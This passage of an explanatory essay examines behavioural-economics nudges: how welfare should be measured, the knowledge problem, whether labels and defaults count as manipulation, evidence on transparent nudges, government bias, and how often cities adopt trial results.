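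*Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019) summarises Sugden's answer to Sunstein, which is that we shouldn't compare a person's preferences before and after a nudge, because if her preferences depend on the context, nobody can use them to decide which context she should be in.

### The rational chooser inside

Thaler and Sunstein count a decision as bad if the person would change it given perfect information, reasoning and self-control. This suggests that a designer could learn what is good for each person by working out what she would choose under those conditions, and then steer her towards it.

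Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. They argue that it treats a person as a perfectly rational chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. On this view, the designer has to find out what the inner chooser wants. But behavioural economists have no evidence that such a chooser exists, and they had set out to replace this picture of people.

Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed one method of purification in 2001. In their example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers, then removes the loss aversion and the uneven weighting of probabilities.

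Applied to the woman who turned down a coin toss that would win her $150 or lose her $100, the method sets k to 1 and gives each side of the coin a weight of one half. The bet is then worth:

0.5 × 82.2 − 0.5 × 57.5 = 12.3

The purified woman accepts a bet that the real one refused. Infante and colleagues question whether the real woman's refusal was a mistake, since she knew that the chance of heads was one half. The method treats her refusal as an error only because it is built on the assumption that a rational person would follow the standard model. Infante and colleagues don't object to a doctor using the method as a practical simplification, as long as she doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted.

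They also return to the cafeteria, where Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's willpower. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. But logic doesn't determine how much pleasure is worth how much health, so he may conclude that neither is better overall. If he then takes the more prominent one, he has made no error. Removing all of Joe's errors may therefore leave him just as responsive to the display.

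This criticism does not apply to every nudge. Infante and colleagues accept that someone has made a mistake if complicated tariffs lead her to pay more than she needs to for the same electricity. Employees who choose a health plan that costs more whatever happens have also made a mistake. And if Joe really has no preference, the cafeteria director does him no wrong by putting the fruit first, though she can't claim that she was giving him what he wanted.

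Sunstein replies that Sugden has misunderstood what the standard is for. He and Thaler accept that nudges are paternalistic, and they use people's own judgement to limit the paternalism, not to deny it. In his rejoinder, Sugden says that *Nudge* sometimes takes the standard to mean that people already want to make the choice but struggle to do so, and sometimes that they would want to make it if they reasoned perfectly. Luke and Ted fit the first reading, but someone who sees nothing wrong with her diet fits only the second. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* agrees that purified preferences are the wrong standard, but argues that designers can tell by other means when people are choosing badly.

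### Counting only the choices that agree

Infante and colleagues describe a more cautious method that Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed in two papers published in 2007 and 2009. It relies on people's actual choices and does not require guessing about an inner chooser.

1. Observe what a person chooses from the same options in different conditions, such as a different display or time of day.
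2. Discard any choice she made when something impaired her ability to take in the information, think it through or act on her decision.
3. Rank one option above another only if the remaining choices between them agree.

Suppose a diner picks fruit over soup wherever each is placed on the counter, except on a day when a sign wrongly says that the soup is free. The designer ignores that day's choice and ranks fruit above soup. Between cake and fruit, the same diner picks whichever is in front. If the diner understood her options in both arrangements, the designer can't rank cake and fruit.

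The cafeteria director therefore can't use the method to decide how to order the cake and fruit. She could get an answer by discarding more choices, but it would depend on which ones she discarded. Apples rank above Mars bars if she treats afternoon hunger as an impairment, but the ranking may be reversed if she decides that people who have just had lunch can't imagine being hungry. In Bernheim's later work on pensions, the best default similarly depended on why employees stayed with it.

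A designer can sometimes use evidence to justify discarding a choice. An employer can test whether employees understood what each health plan would cost them, and ignore the choices of those who did not. It is much harder to test whether someone was too hungry to know what she wanted.

### Opportunity instead of preference

Sugden would give up the search for people's true preferences. His opportunity criterion, set out in 2004, judges an arrangement by what people are free to choose, whether or not their choices are consistent. Joe may take cake on Monday and fruit on Tuesday, and nobody has to decide which choice reflects his true preference. Infante and colleagues point out that economists usually address their advice to an imaginary benevolent planner. If officials are instead the agents of citizens, citizens may want their choices respected even though they know those choices vary with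 context.

The criterion protects people from a designer who thinks she knows better, but it also ignores some real gains and losses. Sunstein tells of Edna, a professor who thinks joining her university's pension plan is a terrific idea but never gets round to it. When the university enrols her automatically, she is very glad. Edna could have joined before and can leave now, so she has gained no opportunity. An employer who adds an overpriced health plan to the menu likewise takes no opportunity away, even if many employees choose it by mistake.

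The criterion also doesn't favour either cafeteria layout, because both offer the same dishes at the same prices. Someone who adopts it can use it to object to banning cake, but not to moving the cake.

### The knowledge problem

Even a designer who has settled on a standard needs a great deal of information to apply it. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman called this the knowledge problem in a 2009 article. Among the things a designer has to know are:

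- people's true preferences, such as how much of her pay an employee would save if she made no mistakes;
- the size of the bias, since showing that a bias exists doesn't reveal how far to push against it;
- how far people already correct themselves, for example by setting up a standing order or asking a friend to nag them;
- how much people differ, because one default has to serve all of them.

Suppose an employee would ideally save 10 per cent of her pay. Present bias lowers her saving by 4 points, but she knows this and has set up a standing order that adds back 3, so she saves 9 per cent. Her employer reads about the 4-point bias and introduces a nudge that raises her saving by 4 points. She now saves 13 per cent and is 3 points from her ideal instead of 1. The same nudge moves a colleague with the same ideal and no bias from 10 per cent to 14.

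Even the size of a bias is hard to establish. Estimates of present bias, for example, depend on whether researchers measure it with money or with other rewards.

Defenders of nudging can answer that the designer needs to know only enough to improve on the existing arrangement, which somebody probably chose with even less thought. She can also learn from people whose choices don't depend on how the options are presented, an approach that the legal scholar Jacob Goldin has developed. In the earlier cafeteria example, though, as many customers always took fruit as always took cake, so the director can't use their choices to decide which to favour.

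Suppose that of 100 customers, 50 always take fruit, 10 always take cake, and 40 take whichever comes first. The designer would have some reason to put the fruit first, but she would be assuming that the 40 resemble the other 60. People who always choose the same dish may care more about food than those who take whichever comes first.

### What would people pay for a nudge?

Economists have tried to solve part of the knowledge problem by measuring how much people value a nudge. In *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, Allcott and Kessler (2015) asked people to put a price on home energy reports, which are letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours'.

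A utility company in New York State sent up to four reports to nearly 10,000 households over the winter of 2014–15. The last one came with a survey that offered a series of choices, for example between a $10 cheque and a $9 cheque plus four more reports. Anyone who preferred the second option valued the reports at $1 or more. People could also accept a smaller cheque to stop the reports. Households got cheques or reports according to their answers.

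According to J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, households would pay an average of $2.80 for a second year of reports, and one in five would pay at least $9. But 34 per cent preferred not to get them even for free. When people were reminded in the survey that the reports compared them with their neighbours, the average amount they would pay fell by $0.69. Heavy energy users were more likely to say that the reports made them feel pressured or guilty.

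Saving energy also cost households about $2.10 each in money, time, comfort and peace of mind. After allowing for these costs, Allcott and Kessler estimated that the reports raised welfare by $0.77 per household. An evaluation that left them out would make the gain look almost four times as large. Across all the energy report programmes that companies had introduced by January 2017, the overstatement could total $620 million.

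Allcott and Kessler calculated that the company would double the gain if it used an algorithm to send reports only to households likely to benefit. Asking people to sign up would work less well, because inertia would keep out many who would like the reports.

Allcott and Kessler treat what households would pay as an accurate measure of their welfare because the households had already received reports for a year. That experience is a good reason to trust their answers, but the answers can still depend on context. A single reminder caused the $0.69 drop, and nobody can say for certain whether the people who saw it were better or worse judges of the reports. Some households may also have misjudged how much money the reports would save them.

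### Why the average can mislead

Because people respond differently to the same nudge, a designer needs to know who changes their behaviour as well as how many do. Suppose two buyers each overvalue a product by $1. A warning label lowers one buyer's valuation by $2 and has no effect on the other. The first now undervalues the product by $1, and the second still overvalues it by $1. The average error has fallen from $1 to zero, but neither buyer's valuation is more accurate, and the sum of their squared errors is still 2.

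Economists square the errors because doubling a mistake more than doubles the harm. Suppose a drink is worth $3 to a buyer, and its price is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $10. If she overvalues the drink by $1, she buys it wrongly when the price is between $3 and $4. That happens one time in ten and costs her 50 cents on average, so her expected loss is 5 cents. If she overvalues it by $2, she buys wrongly twice as often and loses twice as much each time, so her expected loss is 20 cents.

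The average of the squared errors has two parts:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

In the two-buyer example, the label reduces the first part from 1 to 0 and raises the second from 0 to 1. A designer who looks only at average sales would call the label a success.

Conversely, a label can make buyers' valuations more accurate without changing the average. Suppose two buyers overvalue a product by $2 and a third undervalues it by $2. A label lowers the first two valuations by $1 each and raises the third by $2. Its average effect is zero, but the sum of squared errors falls from 12 to 2. This might happen with calorie labels if some people overestimate calories and others underestimate them.

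### Labels on cars and sugary drinks

*When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied this reasoning in two experiments. In the first, 1,267 American car owners imagined leasing either a car that did 23 miles to the gallon or one that did 30. The researchers asked them how far they drove, what they paid for petrol, and what each car would be worth to them if petrol were free. They subtracted petrol costs from that last figure to get each car's value to each participant, then compared this value with what the participant was willing to pay. Participants earned more if their choices were more consistent with their earlier answers.

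On average, people overvalued the less fuel-efficient of two cars by $135 a year relative to the other, and driving it would do an extra $50 of climate damage. Fuel economy labels reduced this relative valuation by an average of $59. But the effect varied widely, with a standard deviation of $174, and was hardly related to the size of people's original errors, so the average may overstate the labels' success.

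If everyone had responded by exactly $59, the labels would have produced a gain of $4.36 per car per year. Variation in responses caused a loss of $4.43, so the labels left people about 7 cents worse off per car per year.

In the second experiment, 2,619 people chose between packs of 12 sugary drinks and sugar-free alternatives, and about a fifth of them received drinks they had chosen. Allcott and colleagues estimated that people overvalued the sugary pack by $2.56. Health labels lowered the value people placed on it by only 43 cents on average, and tended to have less effect on the people with the largest errors. The labels still produced a small gain because the average error was large. They would have caused a loss if a well-set tax had already corrected that error.

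A graphic warning label put people off sugary drinks more than an enlarged panel of nutrition facts did, but its effect on people who said they "definitely" drank too many sugary drinks was just over a third as large as its effect on everyone else. The average person would have paid about $1 to keep the graphic warning off a pack, and $2 to have the nutrition facts on it. A health department that picked the label with the largest effect on sales would choose the graphic warning, although the nutrition facts probably did people more good.

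The researchers don't expect their exact figures to apply elsewhere. Nobody in the first experiment leased a real car, and the people in the second had answered advertisements on Facebook.

A further weakness of the $2.56 figure is that it depends on an assumption about what a person free of error would be like. The researchers didn't need this assumption for cars, because they could compare people's choices with what the same people had said about their driving and tastes. For drinks, they assumed that a person free of error would know as much about nutrition as a dietitian and would not think that she drank too many sugary drinks. They then used the link between these traits and how many sugary drinks people consume to estimate everyone else's error. If people who know little about nutrition also happen to like cola more, part of the $2.56 reflects taste rather than error, and a designer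 who corrects all of it will reduce their drinking by too much.

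## Is nudging a form of manipulation?

A designer who knew exactly what was good for people could still wrong them by the way she steered them. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch imagine a government that flashes "Brush your teeth!" on television too briefly for viewers to notice. Even if this improved viewers' teeth and took away none of their options, Hausman and Welch think it may threaten liberty more than a seat-belt law does, because a driver who buckles up to avoid a fine has still made up her own mind. *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018) quotes their argument at length.

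Thaler and Sunstein also reject subliminal messages, even if the government announces that it uses them, because nobody could monitor them. The dispute is over how far ordinary nudges resemble these messages. Three cases help to test the resemblance: a label stating a car's yearly petrol cost, automatic enrolment in a pension, and a picture of diseased lungs on a cigarette packet.

### Do nudges bypass reasoning?

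Hausman and Welch define autonomy as people's control over "their own evaluations and deliberation". They think a government should be reluctant to influence citizens by anything other than rational persuasion. The petrol label meets this standard, because a buyer can weigh the figure against everything else she wants from a car. Automatic enrolment fails it to the extent that it works through inertia, because having no form to fill in is not a reason to save.

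Bovens (2008) adds in *The Ethics of Nudge* that people often change their behaviour once they notice such an influence. For example, someone buying a new car may add an expensive radio, though she would not pay as much for it the next day. When somebody points this out, she tries to be more consistent, which suggests that she had been following a rule she does not accept.

The picture of diseased lungs is harder to classify. It gives a well-informed smoker no new information, but Bovens thinks that making an existing reason more vivid can leave a decision fully autonomous. That defence works only if the picture influences people by reminding them of their reasons. In the experiment with sugary drinks, the graphic warning had less effect on people who said they definitely drank too many, although they presumably had the strongest reasons to cut down. Some of its effect may therefore have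 come from disgust.

Officials can steer people even with true figures. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, reviewing Sunstein's book *Why Nudge?* in The New York Review of Books, noted that American officials blame alcohol for 31 per cent of traffic deaths. They do not mention that people drive while impaired by alcohol about 112 million times a year, and that crashes involving such drivers killed 10,228 people in 2010, or about one for every 11,000 of those drives. The 31 per cent figure is more alarming but is little help in judging the risk of a single drive. For that, a driver would need to know how often impaired drives end in a death and how often sober ones do.

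Hausman and Welch accept some nudges, such as cooling-off periods and requiring people to choose, because these counteract weaknesses in people's decisions without favouring an option. They also accept influence where it is unavoidable, as in a cafeteria where some dish has to come first.

### Do nudges impose the designer's will?

If diners favour whatever food comes first, a cafeteria director who puts fruit first doesn't make their reasoning any worse. Hausman and Welch still see a difference between her layout and an accidental one, because deliberately shaping people's choices "imposes the will of one agent on another".

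The complaint about imposing a will largely doesn't apply to the petrol label if the designer is content for buyers to use the figure as they like. Automatic enrolment and the picture of diseased lungs are both meant to produce a particular choice, but a friend who uses honest arguments to persuade someone to join a pension also wants a particular result. Hausman and Welch reply that the friend is trying to change the other person's judgement, whereas a designer who exploits inattention is replacing that judgement with her own. The complaint about imposing a will therefore depends heavily on the complaint about bypassing reasoning.

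The person's own wishes also matter. Bovens is less worried by a nudge that helps people do what they already favour, such as saving more or registering as an organ donor, than by one that serves society at their expense. He also worries about nudging someone because most people like her would regret a choice, since she may be right that she is an exception. Automatic enrolment imposes little on an employee who has been meaning to join, but more on a colleague who has decided that she saves enough and then overlooks the letter.

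### Do nudges make people worse at choosing?

Bovens also fears that people who are used to being steered will take less responsibility for their own welfare. He compares this to a teacher who gets the class to listen by raising her voice, but may have to shout louder each week. He calls this effect infantilisation, and says that whether it exists is an empirical question. It would be hard to answer by comparing countries, because a government may adopt paternalistic policies where people already take little responsibility.

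Nudges might instead build good habits. Most of the savings from home energy reports continued after the reports stopped, so households had not come to depend on receiving them. But a report gives people information they can keep using, whereas an employee whose pension contributions start automatically may learn nothing about saving.

Waldron objects that a nudge leaves a person's bad rules of thumb in place and arranges the choice so that they produce the right answer. Someone else is then using her choosing as "a mere means" to her own ends. This objection holds even if nudges don't make people worse at choosing. Waldron would rather become a better chooser. Clear labels and boosts, such as a short lesson in reading risks, come closest to what he wants, while automatic enrolment is furthest from it. He accepts that individual nudges often look sensible, but he worries about a world in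 which officials and companies arrange almost every choice.

The philosopher Joseph Heath replied in *Waldron, Sunstein, and nudge paternalism*, published on In Due Course, that we need to get away from this view. His book *Enlightenment 2.0* argues that people have always relied on their surroundings to help them think. Someone who does long multiplication on paper is no less rational for needing the paper. The comparison suits a reminder or a good label better than a default, because paper helps with any sum without favouring a particular answer.

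### What counts as manipulation?

Philosophers have no agreed theory of manipulation, as Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, points out. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, starts from the idea of getting someone to do what she was not initially inclined to do. Since honest persuasion does this too, a definition has to add something. Most accounts add one of the following:

- **Bypassing reason:** the influence works without engaging the person's judgement.
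- **Trickery:** it gives her a false belief, a misplaced emotion or a distorted sense of what matters.
- **Pressure:** it makes refusal unpleasant without forcing her, as when a parent makes a child feel guilty for not visiting.

Sunstein's definition of manipulation has changed. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), he called an influence manipulative if it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflective choice. His 2025 book *Manipulation* and *Defining Manipulation* (2025) instead define it as an influence that "does not respect" that capacity. Defaults are easier to defend under the new wording. Automatic enrolment does little to engage an employee's judgement, but an employer who announces it and makes opting out easy can plausibly claim to respect that judgement.

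The accounts give different answers in the three cases.

| Account | Petrol label | Automatic enrolment | Picture of diseased lungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Not manipulative | Manipulative if people stay through inertia | Manipulative if it works mainly through disgust |
| Trickery | Manipulative only if the figures mislead | Manipulative if staff don't know they can leave, or wrongly take it as disinterested advice | Manipulative if it exaggerates the danger |
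| Pressure | Not manipulative | Not manipulative if leaving is easy | Possibly manipulative, as smokers can't easily avoid it |
| Sunstein (2025) | Not manipulative | Not manipulative if open and easy to leave | Depends on whether it informs smokers or merely frightens them |

Sunstein thinks manipulation can be done openly. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he tells his interviewer that he will be so sad if people dislike his book that he may not be able to cope. He then points out that he has just been manipulative. Everyone can see what he is doing, so openness alone does not make an influence acceptable.

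He does not think manipulation is always wrong either. It might be justified, for example, when a doctor manipulates a patient to protect her from a serious health risk. In *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2*, he concludes that most nudges are not manipulative but that some "cross the line". He also concludes that good intentions do not remove the objection to those nudges, especially when people have not consented to them.

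The designer's purpose matters too. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that people can respond to a nudge by reasoning well and still be manipulated, if the designer relies on them to guide themselves towards her ends. Suppose a surgeon who earns a fee for each operation shows patients accurate figures that favour surgery and leaves out equally accurate figures about waiting. A patient who reasons perfectly from the figures she sees will still choose surgery, as the surgeon wants.

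### Advice, resistance and public control

The philosopher Neil Levy responds to the complaint about reasoning in *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink* (2019), arguing that nudging often gives people reasons. If an employer chooses a pension fund as the default, an employee can sensibly treat it as a recommendation, even if she does so without much thought.

The evidence on defaults only partly supports Levy. The employees Madrian and Shea studied seemed to take the default fund as advice, but the default in Afghanistan worked even though a lottery had set it. Levy's defence also requires the recommendation to be good. If an employer chooses a default because it earns a commission, the employee has a bad reason to accept it, even though it looks like a good one.

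Yashar Saghai, a philosopher who works on public health, proposed a different test in 2013. An influence leaves people in control if they can easily refuse to go along with it when they want to. They must be able to notice the pressure and stop themselves from giving in. The flashed message fails because nobody can notice it. A pension default seems to pass, since employees can leave by filling in a short form. But if people behave as though changing their contribution were costly, as Choukhmane estimated, refusing is not easy for everyone, so the same default may pass the test for some employees and fail it for others.

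In *The Power to Nudge*, Schmidt (2017) argues that whether people control the designer of a nudge matters more than the method the nudge uses. He draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree when someone has power over them that they do not control. For example, a man who wants to eat less sugar might give his partner the key to his sweet cupboard, on the condition that he can have it back at a day's notice. She can then lock him out, but only on his terms, so she does not dominate him as she would if she had taken the key without asking.

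Schmidt argues that a watchful person should be able to spot each government nudge and understand its purpose with reasonable effort, a standard he takes from Bovens. He also wants citizens to be able to contest these nudges through elections, courts, the press and campaign groups. He argues that nudges can meet this standard at least as well as other policies, since a change of default is easier to understand than the rules on car safety or farm subsidies. Companies' nudges usually fail it, and he thinks governments should use regulation and their own nudges to contain them.

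This is a good answer to the complaint that nudges impose someone else's will, if governments really are under such control. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about reasoning, because citizens could vote for frightening pictures that exaggerate a danger, and the pictures would still mislead the people who saw them.

### Does a nudge still work when people know about it?

Bovens suspected that nudges "work best in the dark". If so, designers would have to choose between being open and being effective. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, tested this by combining 117 results from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants in all. Each study compared nudges with and without a message disclosing them.

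Disclosure did not weaken the nudges. If anything, people who saw the message did slightly more of what the nudge encouraged, with an average difference of 0.12 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23) on a version of Cohen's d adjusted for small samples. Disclosure had no clear effect on people's intentions or on how they felt about the nudge.

Bruns and colleagues call the gain in behaviour robust, but several of their own checks suggest otherwise:

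- Two of three corrections for publication bias moved the average slightly below zero, while the third raised it to 0.40.
- Among studies that also had a group with no nudge, disclosed and undisclosed nudges worked about equally well.
- Preregistered results averaged 0.04, compared with 0.16 for the others.
- Some messages asked participants to help the researchers, which could have increased compliance by itself.

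The data therefore give little support to Bovens's suspicion, at least for defaults, which account for 103 of the 117 results. They provide much less evidence about other nudges, or about decisions that matter. Almost all the studies used hypothetical choices or small stakes. Only two results, both about food, came from field experiments with real consequences, and they averaged 0.02.

People who keep a default after being told about it have not necessarily consented to it. They may stay because leaving takes effort, which disclosure does not reduce. For example, an employee may read a notice that they have been enrolled in a pension by default, decide to leave and never get round to it.

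Robin Cuypers's *Is a transparent nudge a better one?* (Behavioural Public Policy Blog, 2026) describes a newer experiment that also measured how free people felt. The researchers showed 1,916 people an imaginary restaurant menu. Most saw a version that presented the sustainable dishes as the "chef's choice", in a separate frame and with sustainability scores. Some of these people also read one of four messages, which disclosed that the menu was meant to influence them, what it was meant to achieve, how it worked, or all three.

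The nudge led more people to choose a sustainable dish, but it also made them feel slightly less autonomous. None of the four messages significantly changed either result. This may be because a framed panel is easy to notice, so the messages added little to what people had already seen. The study could also have missed small effects. If its six groups were equal in size, each had about 320 people, which is enough to reliably detect a difference of d = 0.22 but not one of 0.12.

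Feeling free is also an imperfect guide to being free, since the victim of a successful trick feels no loss of control. A questionnaire about feelings would miss the clearest ethical problem with this menu, which is that the label "chef's choice" is false if no chef chose the dishes.

### Do people approve of nudges?

In 2016 Lucia Reisch and Sunstein published surveys on 15 nudges in Denmark, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy and Britain. Majorities generally supported the kinds of nudges that democratic governments already use or are considering, such as calorie labels, though support was lower in Denmark and Hungary. A later survey of eight more countries found very high support in China and South Korea and more caution in Japan.

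Public approval of a nudge depends heavily on its goal. The less popular ideas in the European surveys included subliminal messages in cinemas and a default that would take a charitable donation from taxpayers unless they objected. Schmidt reports that people mainly ask whether they agree with a nudge's purpose, whether it fits their values and interests, and whether it works. According to Bruns and colleagues, the public also prefers open nudges to covert ones.

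David Tannenbaum, Craig Fox and Todd Rogers showed in 2017 that Americans judged the same kind of nudge more favourably when it served a policy they liked or came from a president they supported. Liberals were more comfortable with it under Barack Obama, and conservatives under George W. Bush. Since the method was the same in both cases, these people were judging the politics more than the nudge, so their approval is poor evidence about whether the method is manipulative.

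Even well-considered approval from a majority would not be consent from everyone. Suppose 80 of 100 employees want automatic enrolment and 20 object to anyone steering their savings. The majority's support may give the employer a good reason to go ahead, but the 20 have not consented. Bovens wants a watchful person to be able to detect every nudge, partly to protect such minorities. This protects the 20 employees only if they notice that they have been enrolled and can leave without much trouble.

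## Can governments be trusted to design people's choices?

Schmidt's defence of nudging relies on citizens being able to control the governments that nudge them. In *Paternalism and Psychology* (2006), the Harvard economist Edward Glaeser gave reasons to doubt that they do this well. He accepted that people make many mistakes, but argued that they are likely to make more as voters and officials than as shoppers. If he is right, evidence of human error is a reason to leave more decisions to individuals.

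### Who has more reason to get it right?

Glaeser assumes that people can avoid mistakes by making an effort, and that they try harder when they have more to lose. Suppose a product would leave each buyer worse off by an amount L. Before looking into it, a buyer thinks there is an even chance that it is harmful. She keeps investigating until a slightly better chance of learning the truth costs as much as it is worth to her. An official who decides on her behalf does the same, but cares only a fraction f as much about her losses as she does. The rule is:

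marginal cost of learning = f × 0.5 × L

For the buyer, f is 1. For a voter, it is the chance that her vote will decide the election. If it costs 50P² dollars to learn the truth with probability P, the marginal cost is 100P dollars, which gives these results:

| Who decides | f | P if L is $100 | P if L is $180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 1 | 50% | 90% |
| Official | 0.2 | 10% | 18% |
| Voter | 0.05 | 2.5% | 4.5% |

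The buyer's lead over the official grows from 40 to 72 percentage points as the mistake becomes more serious. This is why Glaeser thinks larger human errors strengthen the case for limited government. It also costs companies less to mislead a few officials than to mislead millions of shoppers.

The model leaves out the advantage governments have in being able to investigate once for everybody. If an official decides for a million people and cares a thousandth as much about each as they do about themselves, he has a thousand times as much reason to investigate as a single buyer. Glaeser accepts that governments may learn more efficiently this way, but attributes the advantage to the nature of information rather than to paternalism. A government could use this advantage by publishing what it finds and letting people decide.

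Elections can correct people's mistakes or spread them. If 60 of 100 voters judge a product correctly, majority rule protects all 100, but if only 40 do, it imposes the majority's mistake on everyone.

Glaeser cites evidence that people shop around more for medicines when they are uninsured or will need the drug regularly. By contrast, 63 per cent of Americans in a 1998 poll thought their government spent more on foreign aid than on Medicare, its health insurance for older people. But people sometimes make mistakes even when spending their own money, like the employees who chose health plans that cost them more however much care they needed.

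### Why mild measures might be harder to control

Glaeser thinks mild paternalism usually does less damage than taxes or bans but is easier for governments to abuse. Voters can see the size of a tax, and the people who pay it will oppose it. It is harder to tell when a health campaign has gone too far, and a campaign that frightens people makes the politicians behind it more popular. A government that becomes skilled at persuading people to save could also use that skill to stay in power.

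Frightening messages harm people who don't change their behaviour. Someone who keeps smoking despite gruesome warnings enjoys it less and nobody gains, whereas a higher tax on smokers at least helps fund public services. Such campaigns can also make other people despise smokers.

These objections mainly concern attempts to change people's beliefs, which is what Glaeser concentrates on. They apply less to a pension default, because employees can see the deduction on their payslips.

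### Slippery slopes

Rizzo and Whitman, who wrote about the knowledge problem, also argue that mild measures make harsher ones more likely. In *Little Brother Is Watching You*, they say the risk is greatest when policies differ by small steps with no clear line between them. A promise by today's politicians to stop in time does not remove the risk, because other politicians will make the later decisions.

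Whitman (2007), in *Paternalist Slopes*, lists five ways in which this can happen. Automatic enrolment in pensions can illustrate them:

- **Changed incentives.** Employees stop planning for retirement because their employer does it for them, so officials see more need to decide on their behalf.
- **Enforcement.** Some employers press staff to opt out, so the government restricts opting out.
- **Deference to authority.** Voters trust the experts who recommended the default, and accept their next proposal without much thought.
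- **Simple principles.** "People should save" is easier to apply than "people should save unless they have a good reason not to".
- **A new status quo.** Once nearly everyone saves 3 per cent, making it compulsory looks like a small change.

Rizzo and Whitman say that slippery slopes can occur even if politicians are fully rational, but are more likely if politicians share the biases of the people they want to help. Thaler mocked the argument in "Fear of Falling" (Cato Unbound, 2010), where he said its supporters had "nudgephobia", the fear of being nudged down a slope while standing on a flat surface.

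Glaeser's main evidence that mild steering leads to stricter rules is the history of cigarette regulation. After the US Surgeon General declared smoking a health hazard in 1964, Congress required warnings on packets. Average consumption fell from 2,768 cigarettes per person in 1963 to 1,320 in 2004. Taxes changed little at first, but support for taxing and regulating smoking grew as more people came to see it as harmful, and courts and legislatures acted.

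This sequence fits the slippery-slope argument, but it does not prove that the warnings caused the later rules. Growing evidence that smoking kills smokers and harms bystanders could have led to both. A better test would compare places that introduced warnings with similar places that did not.

Governments have a mixed record on pensions. The United States used to let employers decide whether to enrol employees automatically, but now requires it for most new plans, though employees can still opt out. Lithuania abolished automatic enrolment.

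### Are officials biased too?

Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, tested 2,878 staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development, which ran British foreign aid. In one task, staff read a small table of results. Some saw figures on whether a skin cream helped a rash, and others saw identical figures on whether raising the minimum wage helped the poorest 40 per cent.

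The researchers chose figures that would mislead anyone who looked at only part of the table. Suppose 225 of 300 patients who use a cream get better, compared with 105 of 125 who don't use it. More users than non-users recover, but the recovery rate is 75 per cent for users and 84 per cent for non-users, which suggests that the cream does harm.

Sixty-five per cent of staff read the skin cream table correctly, but only 45 per cent got the minimum wage table right, which is worse than guessing between the two possible answers. Staff also tended to make mistakes that suited their politics:

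- When the figures showed that a higher minimum wage reduced poor people's incomes, staff who most favoured equality were 6.3 percentage points less likely to read them correctly than staff with neutral views.
- When the figures showed the opposite, staff who most favoured large income differences were 7.2 points less likely to do so.

These gaps are much smaller than the 20-point difference between the two topics. Some of that difference may be due to the more complicated description of the minimum wage study.

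The other task tested framing. Staff chose between two treatments for a disease expected to infect 12,000 people. One would save 4,000 for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Only 22 per cent chose the gamble. When the researchers described the same options by the number who would die, 65 per cent chose the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman had found 28 and 78 per cent in a similar experiment with students in 1981.

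Professional experience evidently did not protect these officials from framing. But the study did not give the same tasks to ordinary citizens, so we can't tell from it whether officials are more biased than the people they would steer. It also offered no reward for correct answers, so it does not test Glaeser's claim about incentives.

Banuri and colleagues then had 81 economists from the British department do the tasks alone and, later the same day, in pairs. Pairs read the tables more accurately, though practice may have helped. Discussion did not reduce the framing effect. A ministry could therefore ask colleagues to check each other's reading of the data, but it would do better to describe every option by both lives saved and deaths.

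### Do governments use what works?

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials that the Behavioural Insights Team's North American branch ran with 30 US cities between 2015 and 2019. Most tested a letter or an email, such as one asking people to pay overdue fines. From 2021 the researchers asked each city department whether it had used any of the tested messages since the trial, and departments had done so after only 27 per cent of the trials.

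| Type of trial | Share adopted | Experts' average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or negative effect | 25% (4 of 16) | 11% |
| Positive effect, not statistically significant | 25% (6 of 24) | 23% |
| Positive and significant effect | 30% (10 of 33) | 47% |
| Changed an existing message | 67% (14 of 21) | 41% |
| Introduced a new message | 12% (6 of 52) | 30% |

How well a message worked made surprisingly little difference to whether it was adopted. Adoption rose from 17 per cent for the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38 per cent for the third with the largest, but with so few trials this could be chance. The most important factor was whether the city already sent a similar message. If it did, staff only had to change the wording. Otherwise, someone had to arrange for the new message to go out again, which usually didn't happen.

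The gap was just as large for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send, so money does not explain it. Staff had not forgotten the results either, since 14 of the 15 who recalled them did so correctly. City employees said it would help most if their leaders made adoption a priority, and they rated stronger evidence and simple reminders as the least helpful.

DellaVigna and colleagues calculated that the cities achieved about a third of the improvement they would have achieved by adopting every effective message. Like employees who keep a pension default, the cities went on doing what they already did. This is a different failing from the abuse that Glaeser fears.

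The problem extends beyond nudges and cities. Linos reports that fewer than a third of 41 trials funded by the US Agency for International Development led to large-scale adoption. Bad results can also discourage testing. In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Guglielmo Briscese and John List told policymakers that a widely used programme had failed in a large trial. The policymakers became less optimistic about the programme, but also less keen on experiments.

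### What happened to the nudge units?

Nudges appealed to politicians partly because they were cheap. In *Nudge or tax?*, Harford (2026) recalls a talk David Cameron gave a few months before becoming British prime minister, which he began by asking how to "make things better without spending more money". In 2010 his government set up the Behavioural Insights Team with seven people in the Cabinet Office.

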